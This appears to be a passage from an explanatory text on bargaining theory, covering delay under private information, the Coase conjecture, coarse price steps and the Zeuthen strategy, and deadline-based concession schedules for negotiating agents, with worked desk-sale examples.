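Even with full information, parties can take a long time to agree. If each round costs both parties the same fixed sum, rather than a fraction of the deal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties refuse offers before they agree. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties choose actions that affect their income while they disagree, as a union does when it decides each week whether to strike. Their model also has several equilibria, some with delay. In both cases, the parties delay because each expects the other to hold out, but they have no need to lower their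 demands gradually. To explain gradual concession, economists have mostly dropped the assumption that each party knows what the other will accept.

### Cutting the price to find a buyer's limit

Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80. Only the seller names prices, and the buyer either accepts or waits. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, analyse talks of this kind with no last round. In a process called screening, the seller lowers the price in steps, and buyers who value the desk more buy earlier because they lose more by waiting.

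A seller who could name one final price would choose $60. Half of all possible buyers would accept, for an average gain of $10. If the seller may instead cut the price once, and δ is 0.9, the best plan is to ask $58.62 and then $56.92. Buyers with limits above $73.85 buy immediately, and those with limits between $56.92 and $73.85 wait for the cut. Being able to concede therefore lowers the seller's average gain to $9.31.

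The seller does much worse with no limit on the number of price cuts. The table shows an equilibrium in which the price depends only on which buyers are left. A higher δ means less time passes between prices.

| Seller's situation | First price | Second price | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final price | $60.00 | None | $10.00 |
| Unlimited cuts, δ = 0.9 | $49.61 | $47.30 | $4.81 |
| Unlimited cuts, δ = 0.99 | $43.64 | $43.31 | $1.82 |
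| Unlimited cuts, δ = 0.999 | $41.23 | $41.19 | $0.61 |

A refusal is evidence that the buyer's limit is lower, so after the buyer refuses $60, the seller would like to cut the price. A buyer who expects the cut refuses $60 even when willing to pay $75. If the next price comes in a minute, the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller in this position loses the power to charge high prices. According to the Coase conjecture, as the time between offers shrinks to zero, the price falls to the lowest limit the buyer might have and trade happens immediately. If the seller knew that every possible buyer would pay at least $50, the price would fall to $50 instead of $40.

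Frequent price cuts also speed up the sale. At δ = 0.9, the first price attracts 24 per cent of possible buyers. At δ = 0.99, the seller can name about ten prices in the same time, and together they attract 61 per cent. A seller who wants a high price would therefore benefit from making it hard to revise often, for example by printing a catalogue.

In 1988, Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the argument to talks in which both parties make offers and only the buyer's limit is private. They found that delay disappears as offers become frequent. Binmore and colleagues did not accept this as a general conclusion because it depends heavily on stationarity, the assumption that the parties keep behaving in the same way until the seller's beliefs about the buyer change. Without stationarity, other researchers had found equilibria in which delay persists. Tsoy (2018) notes in *Alternating-offer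 bargaining with the global games information structure* that the conjecture is also sensitive to what the buyer knows about the seller's beliefs.

Rational bargainers can reach a deal quickly even when they have private information. In the supply-contract game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), equilibrium play takes 1.25 rounds on average, while language models took 2.98.

### Waiting to prove a point

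A party can use delay to show that it can afford to wait. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, which Binmore and colleagues describe, a party that refuses an offer can choose how long to stay silent before replying. Suppose both parties know the limits of $40 and $80, and waiting costs the seller $2 a day. Waiting costs the buyer either $4 or $1 a day, but the seller does not know which. If the seller thinks the probability of the higher cost is more than two-thirds, the seller opens at $80. A buyer with the higher cost accepts. A buyer with the lower cost stays silent for ten days and then offers $40, which the seller accepts. This buyer saves $40 on the price and loses $10 by waiting, for a net gain of $30. A buyer with the higher cost would not imitate this, because ten days of waiting would cost as much as the lower price saves.

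The parties move from one extreme price to the other in a single step, and shorter rounds do not reduce the ten days.

Fear of looking weak can also keep both sides from moving. Binmore and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which each party demands the entire gain for many rounds and then both accept a compromise. Neither concedes earlier, because the other would take it as a sign of weakness and the party that conceded would get a worse deal.

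When neither party knows the other's limit, they may not know whether a deal is possible. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, argues that they must reveal some of what they know before they can agree. In Cramton's equilibrium, they do this gradually, at a rate that depends on how much they lose by waiting. The seller first reveals its limit through offers over several rounds, and then uses further offers to screen the buyer. But as offers become more frequent, this delay disappears too, and the price again falls to the buyer's lowest possible limit.

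Tsoy's equilibria look more like ordinary haggling. The buyer's and seller's limits are related, as they might be when both have inspected the same house. In some equilibria, both sides start with extreme prices and gradually move towards each other. In these, a party's limit affects when they accept but not what they offer. The final price can be close to the Nash solution for the parties who agree at that point, but they have lost value by waiting. This delay can occur even when each side has a very good estimate of the other's limit, because the limits are still not common knowledge. Each side may be unsure what the other knows about its estimate.

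Chang (2016), in *Delay in Selling to Buyers with Outside Options*, finds delay when the seller knows neither the buyer's value for the good nor the value of an outside offer the buyer may receive. Delay remains possible even if the outside offer arrives almost immediately.

Rational parties may concede slowly in these models, but the models do not predict a particular pace. Tsoy proves that if buyers' and sellers' limits cover the same range, the equilibria can produce almost any division of the expected gains that leaves neither side worse off than with no deal. Knowing that the other side is rational and has a secret limit is therefore not enough to set a schedule of concessions.

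### When each concession helps the other side's case

In one group of models, the parties concede gradually even without private information. In Compte and Jehiel's (1995) *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations*, a seller and buyer take turns improving their offers and cannot withdraw an improvement. Instead of conceding, either can call an arbitrator, who sets the price halfway between the ask and the offer and charges each party a fee *c*. Every concession therefore moves the arbitrator's price in the other party's favour.

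They prove that no rational concession exceeds 4*c*, where *c* is the arbitration fee. Suppose the ask is $80, the offer is $40 and the fee is $1. If the seller called the arbitrator now, the price would be $60, which after the fee is $19 better than the offer. The seller will therefore lower the ask only if they expect to gain at least $19 by doing so. Suppose the seller lowers it by *C* dollars. The buyer could then call the arbitrator and get a price of 60 − *C*/2, which after the fee is 19 + *C*/2 better than the original ask. The parties have only $40 to divide, so 19 + 19 + *C*/2 cannot be more than 40, and *C* cannot be more than $4. After a larger concession, the buyer could gain so much from arbitration that the seller would have done better to call the arbitrator first.

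If each step is at most $4, the parties need at least ten steps to close a $40 gap. Whether they will take them depends on the cost of waiting. If δ is 0.9, one round of delay costs the parties $4 together, while arbitration costs only $2, so they call the arbitrator immediately. If δ is 0.999, ten rounds of delay cost them only about 40 cents, and step-by-step agreement becomes worth considering.

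At the other extreme, a fee above $20 would make arbitration useless as a threat. The seller would then lower the ask by $18.95 in one step, to $61.05, and the buyer would accept that price in the next round, which again gives Rubinstein's split. The seller can concede this much at once because the buyer receives the gain only when the talks end. A buyer who is already sure of $18.95 loses more by waiting, and so gives up the rest of the gap.

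Between these extremes, lowering the arbitrator's fee makes the outcome worse, because it forces the parties to take smaller steps and they agree later. In some positions neither party wants to move first, so the arbitrator in the model picks one at random, who must either concede or accept arbitration.

In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) show that the result holds without an arbitrator, provided that a concession raises what the other party would get by leaving the talks and that leaving wastes something compared with a negotiated deal. Both conditions may hold when a manager, a court or an international body is likely to settle the dispute based on the last offers. Small steps then protect a negotiator from conceding half the gap and having someone else divide the rest.

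Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) also find, in *The slippery slope of concession*, that a party that would lose a fight can always avoid it by making a series of small concessions, if both sides share the same knowledge and discount the future at the same rate.

### Deals that private information must lose

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in a large class of cases, no series of concessions, however long or well chosen, can find every deal worth making. Binmore and colleagues present a simple version by Toshihide Matsuo, in which the seller's limit is either $40 or $80, the buyer's is either $50 or $90, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each party knows only its own limit. A deal is possible in every case except when the seller needs $80 and the buyer will pay only $50.

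Suppose a seller's limit is equally likely to be $40 or $80, a buyer's is equally likely to be $50 or $90, and some way of bargaining always produces a deal when one is possible. A $40 seller could then pretend to have a limit of $80. That seller would still sell whenever the buyer's limit was $90, which is half the time, and would gain at least $40 on each sale. The bargaining must therefore give a $40 seller at least $20 on average to make honesty worthwhile. Likewise, it must give a $90 buyer at least $20. Each of these types turns up half the time, so together they need an average of at least $20 per negotiation. But the four combinations of limits offer total gains of $10, $50, $10 and $0, an average of only $17.50. That is too little to keep both sides honest, so some deals that would benefit both must fail.

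Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies when the two parties' limits are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, and neither party can be made to accept an expected loss. It covers every bargaining procedure that ends in a price or no deal, however many offers the parties exchange. If both discount the future equally, it also holds when agreement is delayed, because a deal that loses a fifth of its value through delay is worth the same to them as an 80 per cent chance of that deal now.

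If the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $10 above the seller's. It captures 84 per cent of the available gains but completes only 56 per cent of the worthwhile deals. A single exchange of sealed bids, with the price set halfway between them, can achieve this. For example, a seller with a limit of $55 would ask $60, and a buyer with a limit of $61 would bid $57.33. They would miss a deal worth $6, but no other procedure could complete such deals without losing at least as much on others.

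## How does the size of a step change the result?

Two parties can miss a worthwhile deal even when they know each other's limits. If the desk's seller and buyer can only change their prices in steps of several dollars, each may refuse to make the last concession.

A negotiation can be coarse in three ways. The possible offers may be widely spaced, usually because of the protocol, as when a marketplace accepts only certain prices. A party may choose to concede a lot at once, as Carla did with her single $20 cut. Or a long time may pass between offers, so the deal loses more value with each round of waiting. Widely spaced offers force the parties to make large concessions, but parties can also choose to make large concessions when the possible offers are closely spaced.

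A large concession mainly costs the party who makes it. Suppose the seller asks $76, the buyer offers $48 and the buyer follows the Zeuthen strategy in whole dollars, but the seller drops $10 whenever it is the seller's turn to concede. The seller goes down to $66, the buyer comes up to $55, the seller drops to $56 and the buyer accepts. They need four concessions instead of 13, but the seller gets $56 instead of $60. If each concession takes a round and δ is 0.9, the seller still does better by taking large steps, because a gain of $16 after four rounds is worth $10.50 at the start, about twice as much as a gain of $20 after 13 rounds. A seller who could calculate the Nash solution would avoid this trade-off by dropping straight to $61, and would sell for $60 after two more concessions.

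### One step from agreement

Suppose instead that a marketplace allows only the prices $40, $48, $56, $64, $72 and $80. The seller opens at $80, the buyer opens at $40, and both follow the Zeuthen strategy. Their Z values are equal in every round, so both concede, first to $72 and $48 and then to $64 and $56. One more concession by either will complete the deal.

Under the strategy, both concede again. Their prices cross, a coin toss chooses between $56 and $64, and each gains $20 on average. But a seller who expects the buyer to concede can repeat $64 and gain $24. The buyer has the same incentive, and if both repeat their prices, the talks fail. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Holding out earlier doesn't bring this gain, because if the seller repeats $72 while the buyer moves up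 to $56, the seller then has the lower Z and has to concede next.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein solved this last-step game for any pair of utilities. The following illustration applies their game to the desk, and its figures are not from their paper. Let *s* be the spacing between prices and *h* the $20 that each party would gain at the midpoint. The two remaining prices are *s*/2 above and below $60.

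| | Buyer concedes | Buyer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller concedes** | Each gains *h* on average | Seller gains *h* − *s*/2, buyer gains *h* + *s*/2 |
| **Seller holds out** | Seller gains *h* + *s*/2, buyer gains *h* − *s*/2 | Both gain 0 |

If the buyer concedes with probability *q*, a seller who concedes gains *h* − *s*/2 + *qs*/2 on average, and a seller who holds out gains *q*(*h* + *s*/2). These are equal when

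*q* = 1 − *s*/(2*h*)

At that probability the seller is willing to choose at random, and the same calculation applies to the buyer. In this equilibrium each holds out with probability *s*/(2*h*), so the talks fail with probability (*s*/(2*h*))². If the talks fail, the parties lose 2*h* between them, so their expected joint loss is *s*²/(2*h*).

| Spacing | Last two prices | Chance that each concedes | Chance of failure | Expected joint loss | Rounds after the opening |
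|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50, $70 | 50% | 25% | $10.00 | 1 |
| $8 | $56, $64 | 80% | 4% | $1.60 | 3 |
| $4 | $58, $62 | 90% | 1% | $0.40 | 5 |
| $2 | $59, $61 | 95% | 0.25% | $0.10 | 10 |
| $1 | $59.50, $60.50 | 97.5% | 0.06% | $0.025 | 20 |

Halving the step size cuts the loss to a quarter but roughly doubles the number of rounds, which grows as 1/*s*. The benefit of smaller steps therefore shrinks quickly. Going from $8 to $2 saves the parties $1.50 but adds seven rounds, while going from $2 to $1 saves only 7.5 cents and adds ten. The best step size depends on the cost of a round, which a later section covers.

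The risk of failure arises only when two prices tie for the highest Nash product. If a marketplace allowed only multiples of $10, the steps would be wider than $8, but two parties using the Zeuthen strategy would safely agree on $60. If the prices were $42, $50, $58, $66 and $74, the Nash product would be 396 at $58 and 364 at $66, so the seller would have to make the last concession and sell for $58. That is $2 less than the seller would get from an even split, but it avoids the risk.

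The risk would remain even if the talks failed only after two rounds without a concession. With $8 spacing, playing the last-step game in the second round is worth $19.20 to each party. In the first round, a seller who concedes gets $16 if the buyer holds out and $20 on average if the buyer concedes. A seller who holds out gets $19.20 and $24, respectively. Holding out is better in both cases, so unless waiting is expensive, both parties hold out in the first round and play the last-step game in the second.

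The game also has two equilibria in which nobody loses anything, because one party always holds out and the other always concedes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted a single strategy that both designers could adopt, which rules out these equilibria. Rival designers might agree that sellers always make the last concession, but a firm whose programs mostly sell would have little reason to accept that rule.

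The parties can also fill gaps between possible prices by proposing lotteries. An offer to toss a coin between $56 and $64 is worth $20 on average to each party, so it can replace a $60 offer when that price is unavailable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that once their postal workers can offer such "mixed deals", neither gains by departing from the Zeuthen strategy. The lottery need only decide which worker delivers all the letters, because for some probability this is as good as any other deal. Lotteries work only if the parties care about their average gain and not about the risk of a bad outcome.

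### Agreeing in a single step

If both parties can calculate which agreement their concessions would lead to, they could skip the concessions. In the one-step protocol, which Endriss credits to Rosenschein and Zlotkin, each party makes one proposal and the one with the larger Nash product wins, with a coin toss if the products are equal. Each party's best strategy is to find the agreements with the highest product and propose the one it likes best.

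When prices are in whole dollars, both parties propose $60. If the seller asked for anything else, its proposal would have a lower product of gains, and the protocol would adopt the buyer's $60. When prices are $8 apart, the seller proposes $64, the buyer proposes $56, and a coin toss decides. If the seller asked for $72, the buyer's $56 would win outright, and the seller's average gain would fall from $20 to $16. The protocol is stable because neither party can improve its result by changing strategy, and efficient because it always selects an agreement with the highest product. Under monotonic concession, the Zeuthen strategy cannot have both properties when the last step is a tie. If both parties always concede in a tie, each has a reason to hold out, and if they randomise, some deals fail.

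In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) treat all procedures that reliably reach the highest product as interchangeable for most of their analysis. They also want negotiation to need little computation and communication, and a single exchange does very well by that standard. But Endriss asks in the lecture slides why anyone should accept such a protocol.

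A drawback of the one-step version is that somebody has to compare the products, which requires both parties' utilities, while a party can check a concession using only its own. Rosenschein and Zlotkin, in *Consenting Agents*, therefore offer this version for agents that "know everything". If the protocol has to rely on what the parties declare, they can lie. A seller who claimed a limit of $50 against an honest buyer would raise the price with the highest declared product by $5, to $65. If the seller claimed $65 and the buyer claimed $55, no price would satisfy both claims and they would lose the sale.

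A party may also reject the Nash product as a standard. Under monotonic concession, the product results from how the parties weigh the risk of failure, and a seller who expects to be the tougher bargainer can try for $65. The one-step protocol's rules require that standard, so the seller would have to give up hope of $65 before the talks began. Endriss's own reason to keep studying stepwise concession is that it directly describes how people naturally negotiate.

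A negotiator can gain by lying when deals are coarse, as an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 paper shows. Two postal workers start from a post office on a loop of roads with a total length of 8. The first has letters for two addresses and the second has a letter for one, and each would have to walk 8 to deliver their own. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, and each saves 4 on average. But suppose the first worker hides one letter and claims to need a walk of only 6. No deal can then require that worker to walk the whole loop, because it is longer than the walk they claim to need. The second worker has to deliver all the declared letters, and the first delivers the hidden one on a secret trip of length 2, saving 6.

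If lotteries are allowed, this lie backfires. The workers would agree that the first walks the loop with probability 3/8. Including the secret trip made whenever the other worker walks the loop, the first worker walks 4.25 on average and saves 3.75, less than by telling the truth. Lotteries do not always remove the incentive to lie. In their 1996 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent never gains by lying when a lottery picks one agent to do everything and the tasks are "concave", meaning that an extra set of tasks never adds more cost to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Sending faxes meets this condition because the only cost is that of each connection, but delivering letters does not always meet it.

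### A smallest unit of money

Under alternating offers, a refusal only delays agreement, so there is no final gamble. The spacing of prices still matters, because Rubinstein's single equilibrium price depends on the parties being able to name any fraction of a dollar. In *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) analyzed the case where offers must be multiples of a smallest unit.

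Suppose the desk's buyer and seller use whole dollars and δ is 0.98. Both always propose $70, accept that price or anything better for themselves, and refuse anything worse. The seller gains $30 and the buyer $10, so the buyer would like to pay less. But if the buyer offers $69, the seller can refuse that $29 gain and get $30 a round later, which is worth $29.40 now. The smallest cut the buyer can propose costs the seller $1, while waiting costs the seller 60 cents. If the buyer could offer $69.50, the seller would accept it, because $29.50 now is better than $29.40, and $70 would no longer be an equilibrium. Rubinstein's model rules out prices like $70 in this way.

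The same reasoning protects any price at which neither party would lose more than one unit of money by waiting a round. Waiting costs a party a fraction 1 − δ of its gain, so the hardest case is a party that gets everything. If *g* is the smallest unit and *A* the amount to be divided, every division can be an equilibrium when

δ ≥ 1 − *g*/*A*

In words, each party must be at least as happy with the whole amount one round later as with the whole amount minus one unit now. For $40 in whole dollars, the threshold is 0.975. Below it, the strategy of always proposing the same price works for fewer prices:

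| δ | Largest gain that a party can defend | Prices that can be equilibria in this way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $20 | $60 |
| 0.96 | $25 | $55 to $65 |
| 0.97 | $33 | $47 to $73 |
| 0.975 or more | $40 | $40 to $80 |

At δ = 0.9, no price is safe in this way. Shaked and Sutton's proof, adapted to whole dollars, shows that the first proposer then gains between $20 and $22 in every equilibrium, close to the $21.05 in Rubinstein's model.

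Ordinary bargaining easily passes the threshold. Van Damme and colleagues assume an interest rate of 10 per cent a year and a smallest unit of one cent. If the parties make one offer a day, any division of a sum up to $36.50 can be an equilibrium. The limit rises to $876 with one offer an hour and $52,576 with one a minute. At that interest rate, two people dividing $40 to the nearest cent would pass the threshold if they made offers less than about 22 hours apart.

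These figures are for parties who care only about their average gain. If both are equally risk-averse, the range of equilibria is narrower.

Agreement can also be delayed. The buyer and seller could make impossible demands for nine rounds and agree on $60 in the tenth, because each expects to be punished for being reasonable too soon. If the seller made a sensible offer in the third round, both would switch to the equilibrium in which the price is always $40, and the seller would gain nothing. Van Damme and colleagues prove that when δ is above the threshold, such threats can support any agreement, in any round, that gives somebody a positive gain.

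A known last round has a much stronger effect when money has a smallest unit than in the continuous model. Suppose there are 101 rounds, δ is 0.98 and the seller makes both the first and the last proposal. If the parties can name any fraction of a dollar, the seller gains $22.83, so proposing last gives almost no advantage. If they must use whole dollars, the seller gains at least $39. In the last round, the buyer will accept a gain of $1 rather than nothing. In the round before, the seller therefore refuses any gain below $39, which leaves the buyer at most $1. The buyer thus can't expect more than $1 by refusing an offer one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. However distant the last round is, the party who proposes in it gets almost everything. If there is no last round, any division is possible.

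Whether the theory predicts a particular price depends on whether the price unit or the time between offers shrinks faster. If the unit stays at $1 and offers come closer together, δ eventually passes the threshold and any price can result. If δ stays fixed and the unit shrinks, the price approaches Rubinstein's. Van Damme and colleagues show that the proposer's best and worst equilibrium gains differ by at most *g*/(1 − δ), where *g* is the price unit. At δ = 0.98, any division of the $40 is possible if the parties bargain in whole dollars, but the difference is at most 50 cents if they bargain in cents.

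Van Damme and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced because it includes one tiny influence, the cost of a short wait, but omits another of similar size that works against it. They do not expect a cent or a minute's interest to affect how people really bargain, so their result is better read as a warning about the theory than as a prediction that real bargaining will be chaotic. The warning fully applies to programs that exchange many offers a second in fixed units. Patience will not settle the price between these programs, so something else must, such as a convention or one of Schelling's shared clues.

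*A Note on Bargaining over a Finite Number of Feasible Agreements* (Muthoo, 1991) shows that any Pareto optimal agreement in a finite set can be an equilibrium of Rubinstein's game if the rounds are short enough. This applies to two firms choosing between three delivery dates as well as to two people dividing cash. As the rounds get shorter, the loss from waiting another round shrinks towards zero while the difference between one agreement and the next stays the same, so eventually each party would rather wait than accept the next agreement down.

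### Small steps over several issues

Adding issues to a negotiation still does not lead to a single predicted outcome. Younghwan In (2006), in *A Note on Multi-Issue Bargaining with a Finite Set of Alternatives*, analysed two procedures for negotiating several issues and found that when the parties lose little by waiting, both procedures have many equilibria, including some with arbitrarily long delays.

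With several issues, coarse spacing can also stop a party from making a useful concession. The seller who was asking $70 with collection today, and was ready to give up $3, could help the buyer by dropping to $67. If the marketplace allows only prices in multiples of $10, the seller can give up $3 only by delaying collection, which hurts the buyer. The smallest concession that would help the buyer is then a $10 price cut.

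Finer steps solve this problem but create far more possible offers. The number of possible deals grows exponentially with the number of issues, according to Michael Wooldridge's slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*. Suppose a contract has four issues, and each is worth between $0 and $40 to the seller depending on how the parties settle it. Steps of $10 give five options per issue and 625 possible contracts, while steps of $1 give 41 options per issue and 2,825,761 contracts. Halving the step size multiplies the number of contracts by about 16.

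When price is the only issue, a seller who decides to give up $1 knows what to propose. With four issues, the seller must also choose among many contracts that are worth the same to the seller. If the seller is aiming for a total of $80, there are 85 such contracts in steps of $10 and 45,961 in steps of $1. The buyer may like some of these much more than others, but a seller who doesn't know the buyer's preferences has no quick way to find them.

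Larger concessions within the same fine offer space do little to shorten this search. A seller who drops from $80 to $70 in one move still has 42,356 contracts to choose from. A seller can avoid this choice by making small concessions, proposing the contracts one by one from best to worst as the MiCRO strategy does, but could then need more than 2.8 million proposals to reach the end of the list.

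## How fast should demands fall before a deadline?

A seller with a deadline can set a schedule in advance for lowering the asking price as time runs out, instead of choosing each concession separately. Faratin and colleagues designed schedules of this kind, and many later negotiating programs build on them.

### Opening, target and speed

A party's aspiration level is the least utility it will propose or accept at a given moment. The desk's seller cares only about price, so the seller's aspiration level is simply the current asking price. A time-based strategy makes this level depend only on how much of the available time has passed. If *t* is the time since the talks began and *T* is the deadline, the usual formula is

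λ(*t*) = (α − β)(1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/γ)) + β

The party opens with a demand of α and plans to reach its target value, β, at the deadline. The term (*t*/*T*)^(1/γ) is the share of the distance from α to β that the party has conceded so far. This share rises from 0 to 1 whatever γ is, so the concession speed γ affects only the timing of the concessions.

If γ is 1, the party concedes evenly. If γ is below 1, it concedes mostly near the deadline, and the schedule is called Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to improve it. If γ is above 1, the party concedes mostly at the start, and the schedule is called a conceder. The letters vary between papers. For example, *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) uses β for the concession speed.

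The table shows the asking price of a seller who opens at $80 and has a target of $40.

| Time used | γ = 1/5 (Boulware) | γ = 1 (even) | γ = 5 (conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80.00 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| One tenth | $80.00 | $76.00 | $54.76 |
| Half | $78.75 | $60.00 | $45.18 |
| Eight tenths | $66.89 | $48.00 | $41.75 |
| Nine tenths | $56.38 | $44.00 | $40.83 |
| All | $40.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 |

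If the seller changes the price once a round for ten rounds, the last cut on the Boulware schedule is more than $16, which is larger than the first eight cuts combined. A buyer who would have paid $55 refuses $56.38 and then gets the desk for $40, so the seller gains nothing from a deal that could have brought in $15. On the even schedule, the same buyer would have paid $52. On the conceder schedule, the big cut comes at the start, from $80 to $54.76, and the seller undercharges every buyer who would have paid a price in between.

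The cuts shrink when there are more rounds. Over 100 rounds, the last cut on the Boulware schedule is only $1.96. A narrow range of prices also makes the cuts smaller. Faratin and colleagues note that Boulware tactics assume a narrow range, so that the final offer is not very different from the first. If the seller's target were $76, the last of the ten cuts would be $1.64.

The schedule usually also determines which offers a party accepts. In the model of Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues, the opponent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it would propose next. Under this rule, a Boulware seller who has used nine of the ten rounds and is asking $56.38 would accept $41, because the seller's next ask is $40.

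When both sides wait to concede, their later steps can be so large that the price depends on who happens to speak first. Suppose the buyer follows the mirror image of the Boulware schedule, opening at $40 and planning to reach $80. After eight rounds the seller is asking $66.89 and the buyer is offering $53.11. In the ninth round the seller is due to ask $56.38 and the buyer to offer $63.62. The desk sells for $56.38 if the seller speaks first in that round and for $63.62 if the buyer does, and neither ever proposes the midpoint of $60.

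### What waiting costs

Against a buyer who concedes on a fixed schedule, a seller who doesn't mind waiting should concede late. Suppose the buyer raises the offer evenly from $40 to $80 over ten rounds, and both parties can adjust their prices continuously. The Boulware seller reaches a deal at $70.20 after about seven and a half rounds, the even seller at $60 after five, and the conceder at $49.80 after about two and a half.

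Discounting can reverse this order. The table gives the value of the seller's gain at the start of the talks.

| Discount factor per round | γ = 1/5 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.20 | $20.00 | $9.80 |
| 0.9 | $13.63 | $11.81 | $7.57 |
| 0.8 | $5.60 | $6.55 | $5.67 |
| 0.7 | $2.04 | $3.36 | $4.09 |

Competition has the same effect. If the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of finding another desk in each round, the seller should use the row for 0.8. The same figures apply to a buyer who faces an evenly conceding seller and fears that a rival buyer will take the desk first.

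A party with several possible partners can hold out for longer. In one of Faratin and colleagues' tactics, an agent that opens with its best price concedes a share *e*^(−*N*) of the range, where *N* is the number of partners it is negotiating with. A seller with one interested buyer would give up 37 per cent of the $40 range and ask about $65, while a seller with three would give up 5 per cent and ask about $78. Another tactic moves the agent's deadline later when more partners are available and earlier as the talks get longer.

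These tactics are rules of thumb, so Faratin and colleagues tested them by simulation. They compared nine groups of tactics in random negotiations over a single price, where a deal was always possible but the two sides could have different deadlines. Three groups followed Boulware, roughly even and conceder schedules, respectively. Another three conceded more as the exchange of offers grew longer, and the last three imitated the opponent.

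When deadlines were long, agents that conceded at a roughly even rate did best, although the researchers had expected Boulware agents to earn the most. Boulware agents earned a lot from the deals they made but made far fewer of them, because their demands hardly moved until the end. When the researchers replaced the imitators with less rigid Boulware agents, those that conceded most evenly were the most successful. Under short deadlines, agents that conceded at a roughly even rate again did best, and conceders overtook Boulware agents. Conceders also beat Boulware agents under long deadlines when agents were charged for each message.

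Sellers who opened near the top of their range earned more on average than those who opened near the bottom, unless the deadline was short.

The ranking depends on which opponents an agent meets, as Faratin and colleagues acknowledge. The even schedule earned the most against their mixture of tactics, but a harder line would earn more against a population of conceders. A hard-liner who knows the other side's schedule can wait for its demands to fall.

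### The best prices for a fixed number of offers

A seller who knows how the buyer chooses can calculate the best schedule. Suppose the buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The seller can name *n* prices in turn, and the buyer takes the first one at or below their value.

The buyer's value averages 1/2, so the seller cannot earn more than that on average. The seller earns less because there are gaps between the prices. If two neighbouring prices are *d* apart, a buyer whose value falls between them pays the lower price, which is on average *d*/2 below their value. The value falls in this gap with probability *d*, so the gap costs the seller *d*²/2 on average. The same formula applies to the gap between 1 and the first price, and to the gap between the last price and 0, where buyers do not buy and the seller loses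 their whole value, which averages *d*/2.

The *n* prices divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps, and the widths of the gaps add up to 1. The seller therefore earns

1/2 − (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ₊₁²)/2

For a fixed total width, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the gaps are equal. Each gap should therefore be 1/(*n* + 1) wide. The squares then add up to 1/(*n* + 1), and the seller earns

1/2 − 1/(2(*n* + 1)) = *n*/(2(*n* + 1))

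For the desk, this means the seller should space the prices evenly from $40 to $80 if the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

| Offers | Best prices | Share of the $40 range earned | Average gain | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 25% | $10.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $66.67, $53.33 | 33.3% | $13.33 | 67% |
| 3 | $70, $60, $50 | 37.5% | $15.00 | 75% |
| 9 | $76, $72, and so on down to $44 | 45% | $18.00 | 90% |
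| No limit | Every price | 50% | $20.00 | 100% |

The first two cases appear in *Retail Pricing, the Time Distribution of Transactions, and Clearance Sales* (Lazear, 1984), which studies how a shop should price a one-of-a-kind gown. Lazear points out that a second price makes a sale more likely but does not raise the average selling price. The same is true in the table, where the desk's average selling price is $60 in every row.

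The best nine prices are those the even schedule produces between its opening of $80 and its target of $40. The seller gains nothing at $40, so a seller with only a few offers should set the target one step above the limit. Against this buyer, following all ten rounds of the even schedule earns $18 on average, compared with $14.54 for the Boulware schedule and $11.65 for the conceder schedule. The Boulware schedule's last two cuts account for most of the difference between its earnings and the even schedule's.

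Lazear also considers how much a shop can learn when the gown doesn't sell. The price may be too high, or everyone who looked at it may have been browsing. If the shop is sure that a serious buyer saw the gown, the best two prices are 2/3 and 1/3 of the highest possible value. If each period has a 50 per cent chance of bringing in only browsers, Lazear's formula gives 0.6 and 0.4. For the desk, that would mean asking $64 and then $56. As that chance approaches 100 per cent, both prices approach the single best price. Lazear therefore expects the price of a mansion, which few serious buyers visit, to fall more slowly than that of a flat in a large building where one sells every week.

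Evenly spaced prices fail against a buyer who foresees the cuts and waits. If delay carries no penalty and every buyer waits for the last of the nine prices, the seller's average gain falls from $18 to $3.60, well below the $10 from a single final price of $60.

### If a refusal teaches nothing

Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues derive a different schedule from almost the same assumptions in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*. They also assume that the other side accepts anything better than its reservation value, and that this value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. But their bidder does not revise that estimate after a refusal, so in every round it puts the chance that the buyer accepts a price of $70 at 25 per cent, even if the buyer has just refused $65.

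Let *B*ⱼ be the best offer when *j* offers remain, measured as a share of the range. With one offer left, the bidder chooses the *x* that maximises *x*(1 − *x*), so *B*₁ = 1/2. With more offers left, a refusal still leaves the bidder with the expected value of continuing, so the bidder can ask for more. The result is

*B*ⱼ₊₁ = 1/2 + *B*ⱼ²/2

and the expected gain with *j* offers left is *B*ⱼ². The best offers are 1/2 with one left, 5/8 with two and about 0.695 with three. In their example, a homeowner hopes for $300,000 and would accept $250,000. The owner should ask $293,055 with ten offers left, $288,754 with five, $281,250 with two and $275,000 with one.

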